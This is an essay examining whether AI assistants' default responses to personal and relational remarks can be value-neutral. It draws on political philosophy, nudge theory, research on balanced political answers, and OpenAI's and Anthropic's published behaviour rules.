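# Value neutrality in the default behaviour of AI assistants

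## What is a default, and what would make one neutral?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions, drafts text, gives advice or carries out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. An assistant's default behaviour is what it does when neither the user nor the company deploying it has asked for anything different. Much of this behaviour concerns layout and length, but some of it touches personal relations. An assistant may be warm or reserved, may keep a conversation going or let it stop, and may accept a user's account of a quarrel or question it. People who want these defaults to be value-neutral want them to reflect no judgement about which relationships, whether between people or between people and machines, are worth having and on what terms.

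In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define an advanced assistant more narrowly, as an artificial agent with a natural language interface that plans and executes sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. They expect people to use such systems as counsellors and companions, and even to help them choose life goals. They ask that these relationships not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". Almost everyone can agree to that, because the word "unwarranted" leaves designers to decide which entanglements are acceptable.

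### How an assistant gets its defaults

Developers start from a language model, a program trained on a very large collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. At that stage it has no settled manner and will continue a consoling letter or a cruel one. The developer then trains it on example conversations that show the kind of reply it should give. Next, raters usually compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the assistant towards replies that the second model scores highly. If the raters tend to prefer warmer replies, the assistant becomes warmer, whether or not anybody at the company decided that it should.

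Developers also write rules for the behaviour they intend (OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, Anthropic as Claude's constitution) and use them to guide training. A company that builds a product on the model, such as a bank or a tutoring service, then adds its own instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message. The default is how the model behaves when neither those instructions nor the user's requests specify what to do. OpenAI both develops the model behind ChatGPT and runs the product, which makes defaults and instructions harder to tell apart.

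Defaults differ between makers even when the prompt is identical. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the same politically charged questions to five models with as little prompting as possible. On average, liberals approved of the default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than conservatives did, but this was not true of Grok's answers. The study covers only politics, so it is not evidence of a lean in other areas, such as friendship advice.

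In personal life, the defaults matter mainly through reliance, emotional attachment and persuasion. Reliance is turning to an assistant, rather than to oneself or other people, for a task, a judgement or emotional support. For example, a man who used to ask his brother whether an email sounded rude now asks the assistant. Emotional attachment is a felt bond, which shows when someone seeks the assistant out for closeness or is distressed at losing it. A woman who tells it about her day every evening, and feels bereft when an update changes its tone, is attached. Persuasion can occur when a user asks for help wording a message to her flatmate after a row. The assistant adds that she was right to be angry, and she sends a harsher message than she had planned.

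### Three senses of "neutral"

The term "neutrality" comes from political philosophy, where the debate has been about states. Arneson, in *Liberal neutrality on the good*, writes that supporters see neutrality as an extension of religious tolerance, in which the state takes no side between ways of living, just as it takes none between churches. This idea has proved hard to turn into a test. Gaus remarks in *Liberal Neutrality: A Compelling and Radical Principle* that most political philosophers seem to know whether they are for or against neutrality, but that there is considerable confusion about what it is.

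Ronald Dworkin, one of the best-known defenders of neutrality, gave a fairly narrow account of it in The New York Review of Books in January 1983. He argued that neutrality restricts the reasons that may count in favour of a law. A government may not justify a law by claiming that a religious life is better or worse than a secular one. It may still hold controversial views about justice and about what makes a good society, and Dworkin thought that neutrality itself follows from a prior commitment to treating people as equals. Applied to assistants, this becomes neutrality of justification, which means that a default is neutral if the reasons for it do not assume that one way of living is better than another. Refusing to help a husband read his wife's private messages is neutral in this sense, because the refusal is based on her rights and does not assume that one kind of marriage is better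 than another.

A default has neutrality of effect if it makes no way of living easier or harder than any other.

Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, argues that the test of justification counts too much as neutral and the test of effect too little. Suppose a state establishes the majority's church because its legislators, who have no opinion on whether the religion is true, expect citizens to obey a state associated with it. Their reason ranks no religion above another, so the policy passes the test of justification, even though an established church is about as clear a case of non-neutrality as there is. The policy fails the test of effect, but so does nearly everything else a state might do. Even basic liberties fail it, because boring and unpopular ways of life are harder to sustain when the law leaves people free to abandon them. Steven Wall observes in the *Notes to Perfectionism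 in Moral and Political Philosophy* that defenders of state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, though he has argued that they do so too quickly.

The test of effect has an odder consequence for an assistant, because true information persuades people. Jonathan Stray, quoted in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, points out that a machine built to have no persuasive effect would have to leave things out, distort them or lie to avoid changing anyone's mind. For example, telling a user what his sister's diagnosis usually involves might well change how he treats her, so the assistant would have to keep that information from him.

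Patten's own remedy is to compare what the state provides to each group. If a town lets any group book a playing field, it treats softball and cricket equally, even if only softball has enough players for a game. The nearest equivalent would be an assistant with a setting for every taste, all equally easy to find. That seems a real improvement to the settings, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the default, because the assistant has to behave in some way before the user has chosen a setting.

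Another, older complaint is that the supposedly neutral standpoint itself reflects a particular view. Thomas Nagel objected that John Rawls's theory of justice presupposed an individualistic ideal, on which the best anyone can wish for is to follow his own path unimpeded. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) treated the related charge of arbitrary bias in favour of individualism as a misunderstanding. Patten's simpler reply is to concede the point. On his account, neutrality follows from a value that is not itself neutral, namely that people should have a fair opportunity to direct their own lives, and the state owes no neutrality to ways of life that deny others this opportunity. A company could say the same, but it would then give up the claim to have no standpoint, which is a large part of what makes the word "neutral" attractive.

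The third sense, neutrality of approval, is much newer and was made for AI. A default is neutral in this sense if people with opposed views find it about equally acceptable. Stray set out the idea in February 2025 in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, and Stray and colleagues later defined it mathematically. An answer gets approval s₁ from one side of an issue and s₂ from the other, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The Pareto frontier is the set of answers for which no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer, which Stray and colleagues call the point of maximum equal approval, is the one on this frontier with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|.

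They tested this with 7,434 Americans, 20 divisive policy issues and 1,600 AI answers. On every issue, at least one answer won high approval from both sides. The answers that did so most often gave a short paragraph to each side and closed by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Average approval of these answers differed between the sides by less than 5%, and people rated them less than 10% below answers that simply took their own side. This is good evidence that neutrality of approval is attainable for questions about policy. Personal relations are a harder case, because the researchers could divide people with one standard survey question per policy issue ("Should abortion be legal?"), and it is not obvious what the equivalent question about friendship would be. Approval also doesn't guarantee truth. Hall, whose research on perceived political slant is described in an article from the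 Stanford Graduate School of Business, concedes that answers users see as neutral may not be factually correct.

### Paternalism and perfectionism

Critics often call a default paternalistic when they mean that it favours one way of living, but these are different objections. Paternalism is interfering with or steering a person's choices for that person's own good, without their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it a little more strictly, requiring that the act or omission interfere with the person's liberty or autonomy, lack their consent, and be solely for their good. Perfectionism is the view that institutions may promote some ways of living because they are better. Wall explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) that this view rests on an account of what is good that does not depend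 on what people happen to want. The philosopher Joseph Raz, a liberal and a perfectionist, held that the state has a duty to promote good lives.

A government that subsidises the arts because great art is worth having is perfectionist, but it overrides nobody. Conversely, a law that makes a driver wear a seat belt interferes with him for his own good, but if he values safety over convenience and keeps forgetting his belt, the law can be justified only by what he already wants. Philosophers call this weak paternalism, since it corrects a person's choice of means. Strong paternalism overrides the person's ends as well, as when the law imposes a helmet on a motorcyclist who really does prefer the wind in her hair to safety.

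A default can work as what the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a "nudge", a change in how choices are presented that forbids nothing and leaves the incentives much the same. An example is enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein add that any way of presenting choices makes some likelier than others, so somebody has to pick one. This seems right, and it means a company can't avoid the problem by not choosing. But some arrangements may still be more objectionable than others, and a company can be asked why it picked the one it did.

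### A long evening conversation

Suppose a user has spent two hours late in the evening writing to an assistant about a bad week at work, without asking for anything in particular. One assistant ends its reply by suggesting that he call a friend. Another only answers his last message.

Neither default is neutral in its effects, unless users ignore the suggestion altogether. If the suggestion works, including it makes a life built around friends slightly easier and a life with the assistant as chief confidant slightly harder, and leaving it out does the reverse. One could compare both defaults with an evening without any assistant, but the result would depend on whether this user would have phoned somebody or sat alone. Patten's definition of neutral effects requires an appropriate baseline, and nothing in the case provides one.

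Under neutrality of justification the verdict depends on the designer's reason, and the same words on the screen can pass or fail. If the designer thinks that friendship between people is worth more than talk with a machine, the suggestion fails. Suppose instead that the assistant makes it only to users who have mentioned wanting to see more of their friends. Then the reason refers to the user's own aim, and the suggestion passes. (It is at most weakly paternalistic too, and on the Encyclopedia's stricter definition a remark that he can ignore is probably not paternalistic at all. Refusing to go on talking would be.)

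The assistant that makes no suggestion can pass the test even if the company left the suggestion out because longer conversations bring in more money. That reason involves no judgement about good lives, as with the legislators and their useful church. Wall records a stricter formula, adopted by some defenders of neutrality, that also forbids pursuing a neutral end by favouring one way of living over others. A company that set out to make users attached because attachment is profitable would fail this version. One that never thought about the matter would still pass, so passing seems to offer little reassurance.

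Testing a default for neutrality of approval would require asking people whether they approve of it. The figures below are invented to show how Stray and colleagues' method would work.

| What the assistant does | Approval among people who put human friends first | Approval among people who value an assistant as a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests calling a friend | 85% | 40% |
| Makes no suggestion and carries on | 45% | 80% |
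| Asks whether he would rather go on talking or call someone | 74% | 71% |
| Says good night and stops | 50% | 50% |

Saying good night divides people least, but it is eliminated at the first step because both groups prefer the question. The question is then selected, with a gap of three points between the groups. If the designer chose the question because she thinks human friendship is superior and has found that asking gently gets more people to call a friend, her default passes on approval but fails on justification. The suggestion to users who want to see more of their friends gets the opposite results, if the two groups judge it as they judge the suggestion in the table.

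### States and companies

This idea of neutrality began as a theory of what governments may do, and most people feel no need to be neutral in private. It isn't illegitimate for a friend to tell you to ring your sister. Patten holds that fairness gives governments a general reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to individuals. A company whose assistant serves many millions of people falls somewhere between the friend and the government.

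Like a government's rules, an AI company's default applies to people with sharply opposed ideas of family, friendship and solitude. But voters have some say in their government, while these people had no part in setting the default. Dworkin accepted that nobody escapes the influence of other people's ideas about how to live, but wanted that influence to arise "organically by the decisions of millions of people". A rule that a few employees write for everyone's late-evening conversations fits that description poorly.

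An AI company still differs greatly from a state. It cannot fine or imprison anyone, and its users can tell the assistant to behave differently, switch to a competitor, or stop using it. It may openly have a character, as a religious publisher does, and nobody thinks that a publisher owes every faith equal space. So the arguments for neutrality that start from coercion, such as the demand that coercive principles be justifiable to each person they bind, mostly do not apply. The argument from fairness applies in part, and more strongly where users don't notice the default, where attachment makes leaving painful, or where every competitor has settled on the same behaviour. Consistent with these limits, Stray and colleagues argue only that some widely used and broadly trusted AIs should be neutral, not that every AI should be.

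The United States once imposed a duty of balance on private companies. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts that, from 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, partly on the ground that frequencies were scarce. Assistants are not scarce in that way, which weakens the parallel. But many people believe that broadcasters responded by avoiding controversial subjects, and an assistant under a similar duty could avoid the subject of friends. For the man with the bad week, that would mean the default of answering his last message and waiting for the next.

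## Can an assistant answer a personal remark without taking a side?

A woman is using an assistant to redraft a job application. Halfway through she writes, "Talking to you is easier than talking to my sister." She hasn't asked for anything, and the company behind the product has given no instructions about remarks like this, so the assistant's reply is default behaviour. It has to respond somehow, and even ignoring the remark and correcting her next paragraph would show her how welcome such remarks are.

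The assistant could accept the remark warmly: "I'm glad. You can talk to me whenever you like." A designer who wants this reply gives most weight to the relief the woman has found and sees nothing wrong with her finding it in a machine.

It could ask about the sister: "What makes it hard with her?" Here the designer cares most about the tie between the two women, and takes the difficulty as something to look into. (The question also invites her to discuss her sister with the assistant, so it may do less for the sister than it appears to.)

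The assistant could remind the user that it is a machine by saying, "Keep in mind that I'm an AI, so I can't know you as she does." The designer wants the user to understand what the assistant is. But the second half of the sentence also treats her sister's knowledge of her as a standard that the assistant doesn't meet. Few designers would want the same reminder if she had praised the assistant's grammar.

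The assistant could also acknowledge the remark and return to the work: "That can happen. Shall we look at your second paragraph?" A designer who chooses this reply gives weight to the user's task and her privacy. If she was trying to start a conversation, she will probably feel brushed off.

Sensible people could defend any of these. The claim that nobody can choose among them without taking a side rests on argument rather than experiment, and the argument has weak points.

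### The cafeteria

The best-known version comes from Sunstein and Thaler's *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003). They imagine the director of a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could put first the food she thinks best for them, choose the order at random, try to make them as fat as possible, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own. If their choices depend on the order, they may have no earlier preference for her to follow, so even the last option may not be neutral. Similarly, the woman with the job application may have no settled view on whether she would rather confide in a machine or in her sister, and the reply she gets could help form one.

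Sunstein and Thaler cite evidence that defaults affect what people choose. Madrian and Shea found that initial enrolment in a retirement plan rose from 49% to 86% when the employer enrolled people automatically. In New Jersey, where the standard car insurance policy left out the full right to sue, about 20% of drivers acquired it. In Pennsylvania, where the standard policy included that right, 75% kept it. These effects are large, but they occur mostly because people don't return a form. A user who dislikes a reply about her sister can ignore it and type something else, so these figures are poor evidence of how much a single reply matters.

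Choosing at random deserves more attention than Sunstein and Thaler give it. They only ask, rhetorically, whether anyone would advocate it. The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson sees merit in it because nobody is then "under anyone else's control". Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, are doubtful, because a designer who randomises over all arrangements will sometimes impose one she knows is harmful, and if she excludes the harmful ones beforehand, she is again making a design choice.

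The four replies bear this out. If the assistant drew one of them with equal chances, each user would still get a particular reply with whatever effect it has. Across all users, the average effect would be the average of the four, which would be zero only by luck. Somebody would also have written the list. Adding a second warm reply to it would raise the share of warm replies from 25% to 40%. Assistants already work partly by chance, in fact, since the program usually draws each piece of text according to probabilities, and the same remark can get different replies on different days. But the probabilities come from training, and the company is responsible for the training. (Making users choose for themselves is, as Sunstein and Thaler point out, one more design that somebody has to pick.)

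Sunstein and Thaler conclude that since some influence is unavoidable, designers should aim it at people's welfare. But in a footnote they say that some questions involve contested values, such as whether it is better to marry young or to live together for a long time first, and they decline to take sides. Whether to confide in a sister or in a machine looks like a question of that kind, so their advice does not settle how an assistant should answer the woman's remark. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, makes the general point that anyone who regards a choice as flawed needs some standard of correctness.

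### Influence and steering

In "To Nudge or Not to Nudge" (2010), Hausman and Brynn Welch had already objected to the argument itself, on the grounds that unavoidable influence is not the same as deliberate steering. Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, quotes their central claim that even where people would have chosen just as badly without help, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* includes one of their examples, in which a driver who buckles her seat belt only because the law threatens her has still made a choice, from a limited set of options, while a man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message has not.

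Two companies may arrive at the warm reply in different ways. One has never thought about remarks on sisters and releases whatever reply its training produces. The other tried all four replies on a sample of users and kept the one that brought most of them back the next day. On Hausman and Welch's view, only the second company has imposed its will on anyone, and most people would probably agree that it bears more responsibility.

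Ivanković and Moles accept part of this. They agree that nobody has to be paternalistic, since a cafeteria director could aim at profit, and that the inevitability of influence is true "but trivially so". But they argue that the moral difference between steering people and leaving things alone becomes small once a designer can reliably predict the effects of every option, including leaving things alone. In their example, a cafeteria manager called Carolyn knows what customers will tend to pick under each layout. If a manager with her knowledge keeps the previous manager's layout, he has chosen its effects just as much as if he had arranged the food himself. Naïve Bill knows the effect of only one layout and could have refrained from trying it, so a customer who objects to his experiment has a fair complaint. A designer doesn't need exact predictions or predictions about any particular customer,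 only a "fairly good idea" of how customers as a group will respond.

An AI company resembles both managers. It can easily count how many users return after each reply, so for return visits it is in Carolyn's position and can't claim that it left things alone. It is much harder to learn whether those users then phone their sisters, because that happens outside the product. If the company adopts the question about the sister in the hope of mending families, it is acting like Bill. So Hausman and Welch's objection still seems strong against well-meant guesses about family life, but much weaker where the company measures the effects. Neither side claims to settle which reply is right, and Ivanković and Moles insist that their argument is neutral about which way a designer should steer.

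### Whether the machine has values

One could also defend the company by arguing that an assistant is a tool, and that only people have values. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) gives the most famous counterexample. About two hundred overpasses on Long Island are unusually low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Winner claimed that Robert Moses, who ran New York's great building projects for decades, specified this height to keep buses off his parkways, and so keep black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, away from the beaches. Historians have disputed the story. Heyndels replies in *Technology and Neutrality* (2023) that this doesn't matter much, since even a merely possible case would refute the claim that artefacts can never embody values.

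The philosopher Joseph Pitt does make that claim, and Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* sets out Pitt's reasoning at length. Pitt invites anyone who sees racism in the overpass to point to it on the blueprint. The blueprint gives the height and other measurements, such as the depth of the roadbed, but none of them is a value. Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs, of a kind that motivates action, so he attributes the racism to Moses and not to the overpass. He argues that if "value-laden" means only that people with values made the thing, it applies to everything people make and is trivial. He also worries that people who find values in machines will blame the machines for their own choices.

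Miller answers that an object embodies a value if its function is laden with that value, it needs certain features to perform the function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. One of his examples is a city bench with high bars between the seats to stop homeless people from lying down. He adds that values built into objects outlast their makers, so talk of such values isn't trivial. On Winner's account, the overpasses went on stopping buses long after most Americans had turned against segregation. Heyndels finds Miller's criticisms of Pitt unconvincing but rejects Pitt's view on other grounds. He argues that nobody can describe a bench or a bridge as an artefact without mentioning what it is for, and that once the description includes purposes, observers can identify values in it too.

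Applying Miller's rule to the four replies yields little, because each has some other reasonable justification (good manners, in the case of the warm one). That doesn't prove the replies neutral, since Miller offers the rule only as a sufficient condition. His point about durability doesn't transfer well either, because a company can change an assistant's manner with an update, while raising two hundred overpasses would be very expensive. An argument by the philosopher David Morrow fits better. According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argues that technologies are not always neutral because they make certain options easier or harder. The woman has reported this kind of change, since she finds it easier to talk to the assistant, and the warm reply makes it easier still.

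Pitt could accept all of this and say that the values still belong to the people who picked the reply. But anyone who wants to judge the default has to ask what reasons the designers had, whether the assistant embodies values they put there or, as Pitt would say, the values stay with them.

### Neutral reasons for different replies

The strongest defence of neutrality concerns the company's reasons for choosing a reply. Defenders can concede that every reply has effects, and even that the effects favour some ways of living over others. They claim only neutrality of justification, which means that the company must not rely on the premise that talking to sisters is better than talking to machines, or on the opposite premise. We can test this claim by looking for a reason for each reply that relies on neither premise.

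Courtesy is a neutral reason for the warm reply, because a friendly remark deserves a friendly answer. But courtesy only justifies "I'm glad". If the assistant is also to say "You can talk to me whenever you like", its designer needs a further premise, perhaps that people should have more of what they find easy. Some people would dispute that, since they value talking to a sister partly because she argues back.

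The designer could defend the question by saying that the remark is unclear and that the assistant should find out what the user wants. That defence is also neutral, but it supports asking "Do you want to talk about that?" better than it supports asking about the sister.

The obvious reason to remind the woman that she is talking to a machine is honesty. If she believes a person is typing, she should learn the truth, regardless of anyone's views about sisters. But nothing in her remark suggests that she believes this. If she already knows it is a machine, the designer must have had another reason, most likely a belief that comfort from a machine is worth less than comfort from a person.

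The brief acknowledgement is the best reply, because the user came for help with an application and her family is her own business. But this reason still depends on the designer's assumption about what the product is for. A company that sells a companion could hardly use it, and a user who had written "my sister has stopped speaking to me" would find the same reply cold.

So neutrality of justification survives, with some trimming of the wording, but it permits too many defaults. Courtesy, clarity, honesty and privacy are all respectable reasons, and they recommend different defaults, so a designer has to decide which of them matters most for this remark. She would naturally compare the possible mistakes, such as brushing off somebody who is lonely or drawing somebody who was only being pleasant into confiding in a machine. How bad the second mistake would be depends on the value of keeping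 such confidences between sisters. Whether the designer counts that loss as serious or as nothing, she is relying on a view of good relationships.

The designer could reasonably break the tie on grounds that have nothing to do with relationships, for instance by choosing the reply that the user can most easily override. That would favour the brief acknowledgement, because a woman who wants to talk about her sister can say more. This works if the remark was idle. But if she was hesitantly trying to open up, she may not try again, and the brief reply would then not have been so easy to override. A neutral tie-break that works in every such case may exist, but it looks unlikely. Even without one, the restriction on reasons is still worth something, because it rules out choosing a reply on the belief that family always comes first, or that people are better off with machines than with difficult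 relatives.

### Approximating neutrality in politics

Researchers who study AI answers to political questions have faced the same problem and settled for less than full neutrality. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable. Drawing on Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, they propose eight techniques for approximating it. Some apply to a single response, some to all of one system's responses, and some to the whole range of AI models in use.

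A tester could check how an assistant handles personal remarks by replacing "sister" with "husband", "priest" or "therapist" and comparing the replies. If the assistant reminded users that it was a machine only when they compared it with a husband, it would be favouring marriage, and nobody could detect this from one conversation. But an assistant that gave a warm reply every time would also pass this check, so consistency is only part of what people want from neutrality.

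Stray and colleagues tested how close political answers could come to neutrality of approval. They took 200 questions from Reddit, ten for each policy issue, ranging from plain requests for information to posts strongly charged in one direction. For each question they generated eight answers: the defaults of five models, an answer from each side, and a balanced answer. Participants stated their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer on seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair", producing 208,152 ratings in total.

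The table gives average approval, from 0 to 1, and the share of issues on which no other answer won more approval from one side without losing approval from the other.

| Answer | Approval, more conservative side | Approval, more liberal side | Share of issues on which no other answer was plainly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% |
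| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% |
| GPT, told to be balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% |

Even-handedness isn't enough for neutrality of approval. The two sides rated Grok's default answers almost equally, but on 19 of the 20 issues another answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. The balanced answer was the most neutral of the eight on 60% of issues. On every issue at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, although few averages were much above 0.70.

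Balanced answers did worse on some issues than on average. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer on abortion than for one that took their side, and liberals' approval was 14% lower for the balanced answer on moving money away from the police. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapprove of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Approval was also significantly lower when the question was emotionally or politically charged, especially for the models' default answers.

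### From policies to sisters

The same experiment would be worth running on the four replies to the woman's remark, but it would not establish whether the winning reply was neutral.

A single survey question is unlikely to sort people into camps here, because how they judge the four replies probably depends less on doctrine than on what their own sisters are like and whether they live alone. Someone may think machines a poor substitute for family and still want the warm reply at the end of a bad day. Stray and colleagues' definition extends to more than two groups, and they suggest finding the groups by statistical clustering instead of assuming them in advance, which might produce usable groups here. But even in politics, views on labour unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to the main division between liberals and conservatives, and there is little reason to expect views on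 family life to divide more neatly.

The balanced format that did best in politics is also useless for answering a personal remark. A woman who mentions her sister in passing does not want one paragraph defending people who put family first and another defending people who are content with machines. Even on carbon taxes and gun control, participants in the political study complained of generic talking points and of answers that ignored the user's own concerns.

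Another question is whose approval counts. Stray and colleagues draw on the practice of mediators and want a source of information that opposed camps can both trust. But the person whose interests might conflict with the woman's is her sister, not a stranger who would handle a sister differently, and nobody would think of including her sister in the survey.

Time makes the largest difference. Each participant rated an answer once, right after reading it, whereas a default about personal remarks affects the same person for months. Suppose the woman has a 50% chance of phoning her sister in any given week, and the warm replies reduce that chance each week by 2% of its current value. After n weeks the chance is 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ, so after a year it is about 17%, and she has made roughly 16 calls instead of 26. These figures are invented, and the true effect might be zero or in the opposite direction.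 But neither she nor a rater could notice a change this small on a single evening, so their approval couldn't reflect it.

Asking her again after a year would help, but it brings back the difficulty about preferences, because the default would by then have partly shaped her approval. She might rate the warm replies more highly than she would have at the start if they had led her to rely on the assistant, but she might be equally glad of the reminders if they had sent her back to her sister. Each default could win the approval of the people it had shaped, much as customers who had eaten at a cafeteria for a year might approve of the layout its director had chosen.

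## What do the published rules for ChatGPT and Claude assume about good relationships?

In October 2025, OpenAI published a sample conversation with a remark much like the one about the sister. A user tells ChatGPT that AIs are nicer to talk to than real people. ChatGPT thanks the user and explains that it is there to add to the good things people give, not to replace them. Of the four replies to the woman with the job application, the most similar is the one reminding her that she is talking to a machine, though ChatGPT's reply is much kinder. It also implies that an assistant should not displace human company.

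OpenAI had just added a rule to this effect to the Model Spec. Anthropic covers the same subject in Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026, but that revision is easier to follow after reading the version from a year earlier, which introduced the rule about relationships.

### Which rules a user can switch off

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and the model should follow the higher level when two conflict. Root rules come only from the Spec itself, and no message can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI, which may vary them, for example by the user's age. Instructions from developers, meaning companies that build products on the model, rank third, and instructions from users rank fourth. Guidelines rank lowest, and even an implied request can override them. For example,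 a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly allows it to swear, despite a guideline against swearing.

OpenAI prefers to make as many instructions as possible guidelines, to "avoid being paternalistic". Because it expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, it reserves the root level for rules it considers necessary across the whole range of users and developers. Most root rules are prohibitions concerning catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude, partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose business.

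The preference for guidelines is a sensible answer to the charge of paternalism, since a user can easily override a guideline with a hint, but it leaves open what the default should be. OpenAI writes defaults down because a model would be less predictable if it had to work out from general principles whether a programmer wants an explanation or only the code. This is a neutral reason for having some default, but it doesn't favour any particular one.

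### "Respect real-world ties"

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section titled "Respect real-world ties" at root level. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section is meant to support people's connection to the wider world, even if they see the assistant as a type of companion. The model should avoid language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

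The assistant's support for the user's ties to other people does not depend on what the user seems to want, although its swearing does. This is surprising, because a lonely evening is neither a catastrophe nor a crime. The closest ground among the Spec's most basic commitments is probably the promise not to let OpenAI's models be used for "undermining human autonomy", which covers the case only if one believes that isolation undermines autonomy. Users can choose a warmer tone in ChatGPT's settings, but OpenAI states that personalisation in its own consumer products should never override anything above a guideline. A user can therefore have a very warm assistant that still directs him towards other people.

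OpenAI illustrates the section with examples about emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. The rule is easier to defend in some of these situations than in others.

If a man tells the assistant that he has fallen in love with it, the rule allows it to respond kindly but not to promise to be his alone, because such a promise would encourage him to rely on the assistant and give him a reason to neglect everyone else. He can't lift the rule by explaining that he has thought about it for a year and knows exactly what he is talking to. Developers can't lift it either, so it also applies, at least on paper, to a company that builds an artificial girlfriend on OpenAI's model.

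It is harder to answer a woman who says she is giving up on her friends. The assistant plainly shouldn't reply, "You don't need them, you have me." But some friends are worth giving up, and the assistant can't tell whether hers are from a rule that favours ties in general. If they humiliate her, leaving them may be the best thing she can do for her connection to the wider world. The assistant could ask what happened, but it would then need some idea of what friends owe each other.

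The rule against fostering emotional reliance depends most heavily on a view of good relationships when the user is lonely. Suppose a man writes that he has nobody to talk to. The assistant can immediately supply some company if that is all he lacks, but if he lacks human relationships, its company is at best a stopgap and may make him less inclined to look for them. The rule fits the second diagnosis much better, and that diagnosis is probably right for most lonely people. But for somebody who is bedridden and has outlived his friends, advice to reach out to others may be useless or even cruel.

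OpenAI takes a firmer line with teenagers. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18, which it says include encouraging the involvement of parents and other trusted adults and making clear that AI cannot replace real-world care. In August 2026 it clarified its guidance on "appropriate relational interactions" for teenagers. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) justifies the principles on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. Few people object to some paternalism towards a 14-year-old, so these principles need less defence than the rule for adults. However, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that OpenAI automatically puts users in the teenage version if its system estimates that they are under 18, so an adult whom the system misjudges will get rules about relationships designed for teenagers.

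### The revision of October 2026

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists the changes but mentions none to the section on real-world ties. The commentator thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The rule on real-world ties therefore presumably still stands, now alongside the values of human agency and care.

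According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. These values can conflict over family life. Suppose a daughter asks for help planning a proposal, and her family expects children to consult their parents before getting engaged. An assistant that follows the family's norms will ask whether she has spoken to her parents, while one that gives priority to her own choice may not mention them unless she does. A designer can't decide which norms are "relevant" here without a view about how much say parents should have.

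The new text also addresses paternalism more directly than the old one. In a passage that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI says a model can fail people by optimising for their immediate approval, or by privately deciding what they "really" want and so substituting its judgement for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think, and to raise those considerations where appropriate. For example, the model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

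This passage suggests that the assistant may point out something overlooked by the woman who finds her sister hard to talk to, but may not conclude that deep down she would rather be talking to her sister. If a user has thought it over and chosen the assistant over other people, respect for her agency is a reason to accept her choice. Under the rule on real-world ties, however, the assistant should still support her connection to others. Newsroom America describes the new guidance on agency as a default, and the Spec ranks root rules above defaults.

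Some users want an assistant to hold them to a rule they may later want to break, and OpenAI leans towards letting them change their minds. Thezvi discusses a user who has told the model not to let him order sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a lava cake, the model checks with him and places the order if he explicitly withdraws the earlier instruction. Thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that. A user who asked the assistant not to chat with her after midnight could presumably withdraw her rule in the same way.

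OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. Infobae reports that the company wants the style of a reply to suit the user's language, culture and preferences, judged from the user's feedback and context. This moves somewhat towards neutrality, because warmth is largely a matter of style and OpenAI now prescribes less about style for everyone. But a user's feedback partly reflects the style she has got used to. OpenAI seems aware of a related danger with opinions. Users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

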